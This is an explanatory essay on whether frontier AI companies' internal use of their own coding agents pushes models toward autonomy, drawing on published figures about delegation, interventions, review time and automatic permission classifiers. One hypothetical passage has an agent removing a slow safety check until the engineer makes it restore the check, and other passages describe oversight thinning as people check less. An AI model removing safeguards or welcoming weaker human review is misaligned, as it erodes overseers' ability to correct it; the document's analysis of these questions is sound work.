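# How AI developers' use of their own coding agents may push models toward autonomy

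## How AI developers came to build AI with their own agents

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and continues over many steps toward a goal that a person has set. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and both use their agents in their own work, including work on their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The people who shape the agents can therefore also give them their own work to do. It is an open question whether this changes what the companies train for and release, and whether it favors different things from what paying customers want. Most of the evidence comes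 from the companies themselves.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a program has to copy the code into the right file, run it, and paste back any error message. A coding agent can do these steps itself. Software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools for actions such as opening files and running commands, and feeds the results back to it.

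*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the person's request, the list of tools, and notes on the working folder and what the agent may do there. The model returns either a message for the person or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request, and control goes back to the person. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

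Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the instruction "fix the failing tests" as an example. Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It chooses which files to open, uses what it finds at each step to decide the next, and can repeat the process if a test still fails.

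Long runs strain this design because the prompt grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Someone watching the run can notice this and intervene. An intervention, in which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent during a task, takes up that person's time, and much of the argument about employees and autonomy depends on this.

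### Autonomy and capability

Claude Code has settings for how often the agent must ask permission. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, a separate automatic check called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the person sees far fewer permission requests. The same model can run in either mode and is equally good at programming in both, but its autonomy differs. Autonomy is how much a model does, and over how large a task, without a person directing or correcting it, whereas capability is what it can do with any amount of help.

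*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses an example to separate autonomy from capability. It takes one agent and one request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI, and varies the user's role across five levels while holding the model's capability constant. On this view, autonomy is a design decision that developers need not tie closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, but a higher score on one of those does not establish that anyone supervises the agent less. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that autonomy can rise only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent, a condition that does not apply to capability.

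In practice, capability and autonomy often rise together, because people give more room to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. But one can also rise without the other. Anthropic has described a "deployment overhang", reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in use. Conceivably, a developer could also train a model to stop and ask less often without making it any better at the task. Ordinary technical progress would not explain that change, which is one reason to look at who wants it.

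### From copied snippets to agents that start agents

In 2021 OpenAI gave the name Codex to a model that translated natural language into code. That model powered the original GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) describes how OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent. At Anthropic, employees began using chatbots in 2023 to generate short snippets of code, which they copied into a text editor.

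Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025, when its own team already depended on it. In early testing, the agent had completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes of manual work, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex that April and a cloud version in May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the cloud agent typically took 1 to 30 minutes per task, and each task ran in its own isolated copy of the project, so one person could start several at once. Users could watch the agent but could not yet correct it while it worked. They wrote out a task, did something else, and judged the result afterwards.

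During 2026 the runs grew longer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that tools such as Claude Code would solve part of a long problem and then stop to wait for a person. Carlini wrote a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended, and set 16 agents to work on a shared compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but it relied on an existing compiler for one startup step, and late in the project new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' environment, so that the agents could orient themselves without help.

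The commercial tools soon offered more of this. In March 2026, Codex gained general support for subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison (2026) found them very similar to the ones Claude Code already had. In April, OpenAI announced in *Codex for almost everything* that the agent could schedule future work for itself and resume a long task, potentially over days or weeks. By June, Anthropic was saying that its own engineering already used agents that "delegate hours of work to other agents".

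### Dogfooding and internal deployment

Dogfooding is a software company's use of its own product in its own work, often before customers have it. GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* traces the expression to Microsoft in the 1980s, where the manager Paul Maritz had a networking product with no customers and told the team to use it themselves. In *Microspeak*, Raymond Chen (2011) describes how Microsoft's Windows division later ran its email on an unfinished version of the Exchange mail server, which itself ran on an unfinished version of Windows. When the mail server exposed a bug in Windows, the division could not send email until someone had looked into it. Chen considers such outages frustrating but worthwhile, since the purpose is to find problems before customers do.

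In that example, employees can stand in for customers because they use email in much the same way, and what annoys them will probably annoy customers too. Coding agents are different because they are also used to build their successors. Anthropic wrote in a guide to its internal use of Claude Code that the product's team uses it to build updates. Employees of an AI company may also want an agent to do things that few customers want, such as look after a training run.

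Internal deployment is a related term from AI governance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies it to systems that only the developing organization can use. The question of employee influence calls for a wider definition that covers any use of a model inside the company that made it, even if the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run internal systems with fewer safeguards and broader access, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. They also call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because using AI to speed up research affects what a company can later sell, and when.

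### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is any process that makes a company more likely to build, keep or release models with a certain trait, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a company has two candidate models that solve the same share of programming tasks, but one stops to ask a question four times per task and the other asks once. An engineer running six tasks at once gets 24 interruptions from the first model and six from the second. The engineers report that the second is better to work with, so the company keeps it and develops the next candidates from it. The company has selected for asking fewer questions without planning to, and the engineers may not know why they preferred that model.

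The process requires candidate models that differ in some trait, and choices that happen to correlate with that trait. Small preferences then add up over repeated choices, but the trait they favor may not be a good one. The quieter model in this invented case might ask fewer questions because it understands the task better, or because it guesses. Either way, it saves the engineer the same amount of time until someone discovers a wrong guess.

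Something similar can happen during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make highly scored behavior more likely. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first Codex agent, this way on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. The score only approximates what the company wants, and the two can differ. Carlini encountered a small version of this problem with the compiler. The agents worked on whatever problem the tests defined, so a flawed test would lead them to solve the wrong one. That experiment did not retrain any model, so it doesn't show how much such a mismatch affects the models that companies release.

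### The argument in six premises

The case that developers' use of their own agents pushes models toward autonomy combines six claims.

1. **Employees hand over larger tasks.** Delegation, which is giving an agent a task to carry out, moves from single functions and bugs to whole projects. At the far end lies full delegation, where the person neither steers the work nor checks it closely.
2. **Supervision limits how much they can hand over, so they want agents that need less of it.** An engineer can answer only so many questions and read only so much code in a day, however many agents are running.
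3. **This wish influences training.** It could do so through the tasks that a company trains on, the way it scores them, or the complaints that reach the people who build the models.
4. **It influences release.** Employees' experience affects which models and features the company puts on sale, and when.
5. **The result differs from what customers alone would select.** Customers also like to save time. The premise holds only if employees want more autonomy, or autonomy of another kind, or want it sooner.
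6. **The new models speed up the next round.** Better agents help to build their successors faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors; Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

Each of these premises can be true without the others. Engineers might delegate more every quarter because the models have improved, without ever running short of attention. They might want to supervise agents much less and still have no effect on training, if the training teams work from public benchmarks and customers' data. A company might build a model around its engineers' habits and then not sell it. If customers want the same things as the engineers, dogfooding may get the product to market earlier without changing how it behaves. AI research could also accelerate a great deal through tools whose behavior was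 not shaped by employees' preferences. Evidence for one premise is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a high figure for how much code an agent writes is mainly evidence of how much people delegate.

A simpler explanation is that the companies are pursuing autonomous AI on purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, both of which Kwon and Casper cite. On the day it launched the Codex agent, OpenAI described a future in which developers keep the work they want to own and delegate the rest, and predicted that handing tasks to several agents at once would become the normal way to write software. If plans like these determine what the companies train and release, the models would have come out much the same without the engineers' impatience with supervision.

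Both explanations predict longer tasks and fewer interruptions, so neither trend shows which is right. If a model picks up a habit that suits the company's own engineers, but it wasn't on a roadmap and no customer had asked for it, dogfooding is the better explanation. A trait that the company announced years ahead is evidence for the plan. Even then, the two explanations may be hard to separate, because the executives who set such goals may have first watched the agents at work in their own offices.

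## What it means to hand off a whole task

One employee Anthropic quoted in June 2026 had not written any code for about five months. That person may have been giving Claude whole projects and looking only at the results, or may have been describing every function in detail, watching Claude write it and sending it back twice. Premise 1 is about the size of the tasks people hand over, and someone can stop writing code while handing over only small ones.

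The figures that AI companies publish about their own agents measure at least five different things. Code share is the fraction of new code a model wrote. Running time is the total number of hours worked by all agents. Task size is the time a skilled person would need to do the task without AI. Intervention count is how often a person had to step in. The fifth is who chose the goal, meaning who decided that the task was worth doing and what would count as finishing it.

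Any of these can increase without the others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data on automated research and development (R&D) come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. They propose separate metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress and oversight.

### One engineer and four agents

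Suppose an engineer has to speed up the software that feeds data into a training run. The engineer writes a small part of the new code, splits the rest into four tasks that would each take a skilled colleague about five hours, and starts an agent on each. Each agent runs for six hours, so together they run for 24 hours, or three eight-hour agent-workdays, during one day of human work. The agents write 90% of the code that the engineer merges into the shared codebase that evening.

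During the day the engineer intervenes five times. One agent has been timing its changes on the wrong kind of machine, and later needs a reminder not to touch a file that another team owns. A second agent gets stuck twice. A third removes a safety check because it is slow, and the engineer tells the agent to put it back. The fourth agent finishes without intervention. The engineer then spends two hours reading all the changes before merging them.

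The engineer steered three of the agents and read the fourth one's code line by line, so none of the four tasks was fully delegated. A colleague who started the same four agents, went home, and let the system merge whatever passed the automatic tests would have fully delegated all four.

| | Engineer who supervises | Colleague who goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | 90% | 90% |
| Running time | 24 hours | 24 hours |
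| Task size | four tasks of about five hours | four tasks of about five hours |
| Interventions | 5 | 0 |
| Time spent on review | 2 hours | none |
| Who chose the goal | the engineer | the colleague |

Code share and running time are the same for the two people, and suggest a day of autonomous work in each case. The number of interventions differs between them, but it would not show the difference on the fourth task, where all the engineer did was read the result. Review therefore needs to be measured separately.

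Running time can also fall as models improve, even if the engineer hands off the same amount of work. If a better model did the same four tasks in three hours each, the total would drop from three agent-workdays to one and a half.

### Code share and running time

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out. Anthropic describes the engineer's role as directing and reviewing instead of typing, which could fit either person in the example.

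A high share can also come from code that nobody would have written before. An article on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very little value. One commenter found this surprising, since the measure under discussion counted only code that people commit to the relevant repositories. That excludes discarded drafts, but Anthropic's employees also use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that would not otherwise have happened. When they commit this code, it raises Claude's share without replacing anything a person used to do.

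Code share is also close to its maximum. An engineer who moves from dictating single functions to handing over a month's project may have had Claude write nearly all the code both times, so the share would hardly change. Most of the growth predicted in premise 1 for the coming years would not show up in this number.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the total running time of the agents in its research organization with the hours its people work. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or almost 25 hours, per workday of human labor. The ratio would be the same whether each researcher kept three agents busy all day or ran 25 for an hour each. OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but that count includes subagents, so a single instruction can add several.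 The organization's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The spending figures confirm that this is heavy use. At the prices outside developers pay, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day. However, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

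Anthropic's comparable figure comes from August 2026, when its main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, according to Soni (2026), in Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure measures how many agents were working but not the size of their tasks, which might each have taken only ten minutes.

### The size of the tasks

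The usual way to measure task size comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers had skilled people do 170 tasks to estimate how long each one takes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability. A 50% time horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people five hours. They knew the field but were new to the particular task, so an engineer working in familiar code would often need less time.

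Anthropic cites this line of work to show how far its models have come. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, 180 times as long. These results measure capability, so they show only that employees could hand over larger tasks if they wished.

A model's time horizon is also different from its running time, though both are measured in hours. The website Ftrain reproduces a passage in which Anthropic compares the two for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, yet only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A turn is a stretch of work by the agent before control returns to the person. Anthropic says METR's estimate measures how hard a task is for a human, in a setting where nobody interrupts, while in real use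 Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it. Agents can also be faster than people. In one incident, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude found the responsible debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days.

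OpenAI's "4-8 hour tasks" are likewise tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, however long the agent runs. Unlike METR, OpenAI estimated these times without timing anyone, so the boundaries between its size groups are less precise than they look.

It is often unclear where one task ends and the next begins. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. This could count as one four-year task or as 800 smaller ones, each taking a little over a day on average, since four years is roughly 1,000 working days. An engineer who hands over 800 one-day jobs of the same kind has not necessarily trusted the agent with anything larger than a one-day job.

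There is less evidence about what employees hand over than about what the models can do. The change is also recent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's own staff still used ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work in the first few months after Codex's public release. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, citing internal data and staff impressions. It also sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in the monitoring of training runs.

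Part of that growth is in breadth. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main internal help channel declined too. Those researchers now ask an agent the questions they used to ask a colleague, but a question about a broken experiment may be quite a small task. The monitoring of training runs is better evidence for premise 1, because it requires keeping watch over time and deciding when something has gone wrong.

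### Success with and without help

A person has handed off a large task only if they can then leave it alone for a while. OpenAI's September report has the most direct figure on this. An AI classifier reviewed research sessions from January to July 2026, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and judged whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. Success rates generally rose for both small and large tasks. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

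This figure covers only successes. The share of all attempted tasks that agents finish without help is the success rate multiplied by the fraction of successes without an intervention. If agents succeeded at 70 of 100 tasks, and people stepped in during 40 of those 70, then agents finished 30 of the 100 unaided. Given OpenAI's figure, the unaided share is less than half the success rate. The analysis also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably include many of the vaguer research tasks, where an agent may need more help than average.

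Anthropic's best-known figure appears to contradict this. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer does not know what the answer will look like. They are the hardest of four levels, above trivial, routine and substantial tasks.

The two companies define success differently. Anthropic uses another instance of Claude to judge each session, and it counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly accomplished what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if someone had to rescue it halfway. Many of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks would presumably have failed by Anthropic's rule. The tasks also differ, since how open-ended a problem is doesn't determine how long it takes.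 Anthropic's 76% is therefore closer to a rate of unaided success than OpenAI's success rates are, but the figures can't be compared directly.

The 76% figure may be somewhat too high. The judge comes from the same family of models as the agent and may overlook the same mistakes. If the engineer doesn't notice an error, the session contains no correction for the judge to find, and a bug that surfaces a week later isn't counted. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, and over six months they may have learned which ones it handles well. They may equally have given it harder ones, which would make the true improvement larger. Anthropic says that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations, but only a drastic change could account for 50 points, so most of the rise is probably real.

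Anthropic also reports that the rate at which its staff intervene has fallen steadily for a year. This is not independent confirmation, because the definition of success already includes corrections. The rate may have fallen because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because people have stopped watching.

Automatic safeguards further complicate the count of interventions. Software at Anthropic screens every action that agents on its main internal platform take, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A block may stop an agent as effectively as a person would, but it should not count as an intervention here because no engineer has to interrupt other work for it.

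In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's summary, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average over all research work would not show this difference. A researcher could reasonably leave an agent to watch a training run overnight but not let it work on inference code unsupervised.

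The two OpenAI reports can't be read together as a trend because their figures measure different things. The September figure counts only successes on tasks of four to eight hours, while the November figure covers shorter tasks and appears to count all of them, successful or not. The reports are compatible with agents having improved a great deal over the autumn or not at all.

### Who chose the goal

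Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career at the company. A new employee gets a specified job, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude has reached the middle stage in engineering, where people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The company sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

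Outside the company, the division of labor looks similar. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, by people in many occupations. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If that holds inside an AI company, where staff know their own systems very well, the company's agents should do an unusual amount of work per instruction even though the staff set every goal.

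Among the cases Anthropic has published, an experiment from April 2026 comes closest to handing off a whole research project. It tested, roughly, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

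People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules before the agents started. The experiment still counts as delegation, since anyone who delegates a task has chosen it. But most research lacks clear scoring rules, and writing them can be much of the work. Because the agents had these rules, they could tell for themselves whether an idea had helped, and had little reason to come back and ask.

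Anthropic also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next mid-project. It picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

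Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgment than the company's staff. Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like-for-like. Suppose, as an extreme case, that three steps were possible each time and the researcher always took the worst. A model that picked one of the three at random would then do better than the researcher two times out of three. A fair test would have to include the moments when the researcher chose well, which are presumably the majority.

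The comparison between the models is sounder because they faced the same moments. Mythos Preview won about 83 of the 129 (64%) and Opus 4.5 about 66 (51%). With so few cases, chance could shift either percentage by around eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. In every case a researcher had already decided what to investigate, so the test measured how well the models could find a way toward someone else's goal.

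OpenAI places the boundary in much the same spot. In September it announced that it had reached the first of the two goals Altman had set, an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan can be very short. An agent could set the direction of a month's work in one paragraph and then write 50,000 lines of code, and planning would be a tiny part of its output.

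### Anthropic's automation levels

A single scale combining task size with supervision would be more useful for testing premise 1 than any of the five measures alone. The research group Epoch AI proposed one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than 60 tasks that people do at frontier AI companies and rated each by how far current AI automates it.

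| Level | How the work gets done |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do all of it, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example to look something up |
| 2, "assists" | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
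| 5, "autonomous" | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The engineer with four agents would be at level 4 for most of that day, and perhaps at level 3 on the two tasks that needed repeated help. The colleague who went home would be at level 5. So the scale distinguishes two days that looked the same when measured by code share and running time.

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the levels to its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their R&D AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured R&D work in August and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. That leaves at least nearly two thirds of the work at level 3, where a person still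 directs the agent closely.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company arrived at these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organized them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

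As with the success rates, a Claude model graded the work of other Claude models. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and the border between levels 3 and 4 is especially hard to draw because it depends on whether a person was directing the agent closely or merely supervising it. The written record of a task may not make that clear. A model that tended to rate slightly high at this border could move a large part of the work from "collaborates" to "leads". The result also depends on how the categories are weighted, because a company can split routine monitoring into many small tasks and leave the choice of a research direction as one.

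The rise in the share of work Claude led is more informative than its current level. According to IT之家, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, while Soni gives 1% for March. By either account, the share rose to about a quarter within half a year. If the same grader applied the same standard throughout, its leniency would have inflated the early figures too and could not easily explain the increase by itself. This is the best published evidence for premise 1. In a quarter of the work that Anthropic measured, people now make a high-level request and Claude does most of the rest, which was rare at the start of the year. Anthropic reports nothing at level 5, where full delegation would appear.

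Outsiders can only partly check these claims. Anthropic has said it will embed independent evaluators and let them monitor metrics such as this one. METR has already had extensive access to study a related question, how much AI speeds up R&D at the company, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR says even people who had seen the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

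## Why supervising agents creates demand for more autonomous ones

In August 2026, people at Anthropic still directed the agent closely in most of the company's measured research and engineering work. Premise 2 is that this supervision limits how much work employees can hand over, so they want agents that need less of it. The evidence that supervision limits how much they hand over is much better than the evidence that they want such agents.

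### When handing over a task saves time

An engineer deciding whether to delegate a task can compare two amounts of their own time. Doing the task by hand takes *h* minutes. Delegating it takes *s* minutes to specify the task and *v* minutes to supervise the agent and check its work. If the agent fails, which happens with probability *p*, the engineer spends another *r* minutes on repairs. Delegation saves time on average when

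s + v + p·r < h

Suppose s = 15, v = 60, p = 0.3, r = 120 and h = 240. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Delegating a task takes 15 + 60 + 0.3 × 120 = 111 minutes of the engineer's time, so the engineer can complete about 4.3 tasks in a 480-minute day, compared with two by hand. The formula leaves out the agent's running time because the engineer can do something else while it runs. As long as the company can pay for more agents, the engineer's time limits how many tasks get done.

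| Change | Engineer's minutes per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 4.3 |
| Supervision time halved (v = 30) | 81 | 5.9 |
| Failure rate halved (p = 0.15) | 93 | 5.2 |
| No failures, same supervision (p = 0) | 75 | 6.4 |

Halving *v* helps more than halving *p* whenever *v* is larger than *p·r*. If repairs took 300 minutes instead of 120, halving *p* would help more. But as agents fail less often, supervision takes up a larger share of the engineer's time per task, rising from 54% at the start to 80% once the agent never fails. An engineer who kept checking a flawless agent as thoroughly as before would finish only 6.4 tasks a day. Better models therefore increase the incentive to cut supervision time.

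An engineer can spend less time checking because the agent has become reliable enough to need only a shorter check, or they can check less even though the agent makes as many mistakes as ever. Suppose the engineer stops checking altogether and never learns of the failures. Each task then takes only 15 minutes of their time, so they can get through 32 a day, but nine or ten of those contain an error that somebody else will have to deal with.

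Skipping the check saves the engineer 96 minutes per task. If a full check would have caught every error, skipping it loses the company more time than it saves when an undetected error takes up more than 320 minutes of other people's time on average (0.3 errors per task × 320 minutes = 96 minutes). A bug in an internal dashboard may well take up less than that. A bug that spoils a week of experiments takes up far more, but the people running the experiments lose that time, not the engineer.

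### What Anthropic's staff handed over in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from that month and February. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, reports that respondents estimated, on average, that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

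That answer is coarse because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who could delegate nothing ticked the same box as someone who could delegate a sixth of their work. The survey also did not define "fully delegate", which some respondents may have taken to mean no checking at all and others only light checking. The question was about what people could delegate, and none of the survey's 24 questions asked whether they wanted an agent that needed less supervision. Evidence on that has to come from the interviews and from how people behave.

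The interviews fit the rule well. Engineers delegated tasks whose results they could check quickly (a low *v*), self-contained parts of a project that needed little explanation (a low *s*), and throwaway code whose failure would matter little (a low *r*). One person didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, where *h* is too small for delegation to save much time. Another described a "cold start problem" because they knew so much about their team's code that explaining it to Claude would take longer than doing the work.

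Boredom mattered too, although the rule does not account for it. Respondents estimated that they would not have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work, and one said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude.

People kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organization. Many expected this boundary to move as the models improved. Some respondents spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, often because they had to debug or understand its code.

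The usage logs show people giving input less often. Between February and August, the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became harder, rising from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The drop in human input could be due to better models, fuller instructions at the start, or people watching less carefully.

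Several interviewees worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Checking Claude's code takes skills that people build by writing code themselves, and the interviewees were writing less of it. One worried mainly about whether they could use AI safely without those skills. Some deliberately solved problems without Claude to stay in practice, while others thought they no longer needed the skills. If those who worried are right, checks will take longer or catch fewer errors. Engineers who find checking slow and difficult have more to gain from an agent that needs none, so the paradox could add to the demand in premise 2 without any technical progress.

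The sample probably leaned toward enthusiasts, because about half the respondents had answered an open call on internal Slack channels. Nobody answered anonymously, so people may also have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. These biases make the productivity figure doubtful but the low figure for full delegation more credible, since they would have pushed both figures up.

The 0–20% answer is best read as a starting point, because the models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A year after the survey, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's measured R&D work.

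### More agents than anyone can watch

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was reporting the limit in premise 2 among its own employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". In August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. That ratio excludes agents running entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻 notes in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

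Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The title, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an employee. "Meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

People supervising agents can no longer read all of their output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimate that a person in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. Much of that text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, but someone still has to decide which parts to read.

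The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an idle agent costs little and a session left open over lunch presumably counts as waiting. Hochstein also notes that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The growth in meta-work is more convincing, because employees chose to spend their sessions on it.

Supervision is a burden because of its interruptions as well as the total time it takes. After an engineer proposes a change to shared code, known as a pull request, an automatic test may fail, a reviewer may leave six comments, or the change may conflict with someone else's. Each problem is small, but it pulls the engineer away from other work. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent commonly handles this follow-up on the Claude Code team, and finds this arrangement more enjoyable because it allows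 longer stretches of concentration. An hour of supervision split into twelve interruptions takes up more than an hour, because the engineer has to get back into the other task each time. Anyone running several agents at once, as many of OpenAI's researchers do, gets interruptions from all of them.

### Approval fatigue and automatic checks

The most routine interruption is the permission prompt in Claude Code's manual mode. Auto mode leaves most permission decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced the feature in March, gave as the reason that with the default prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

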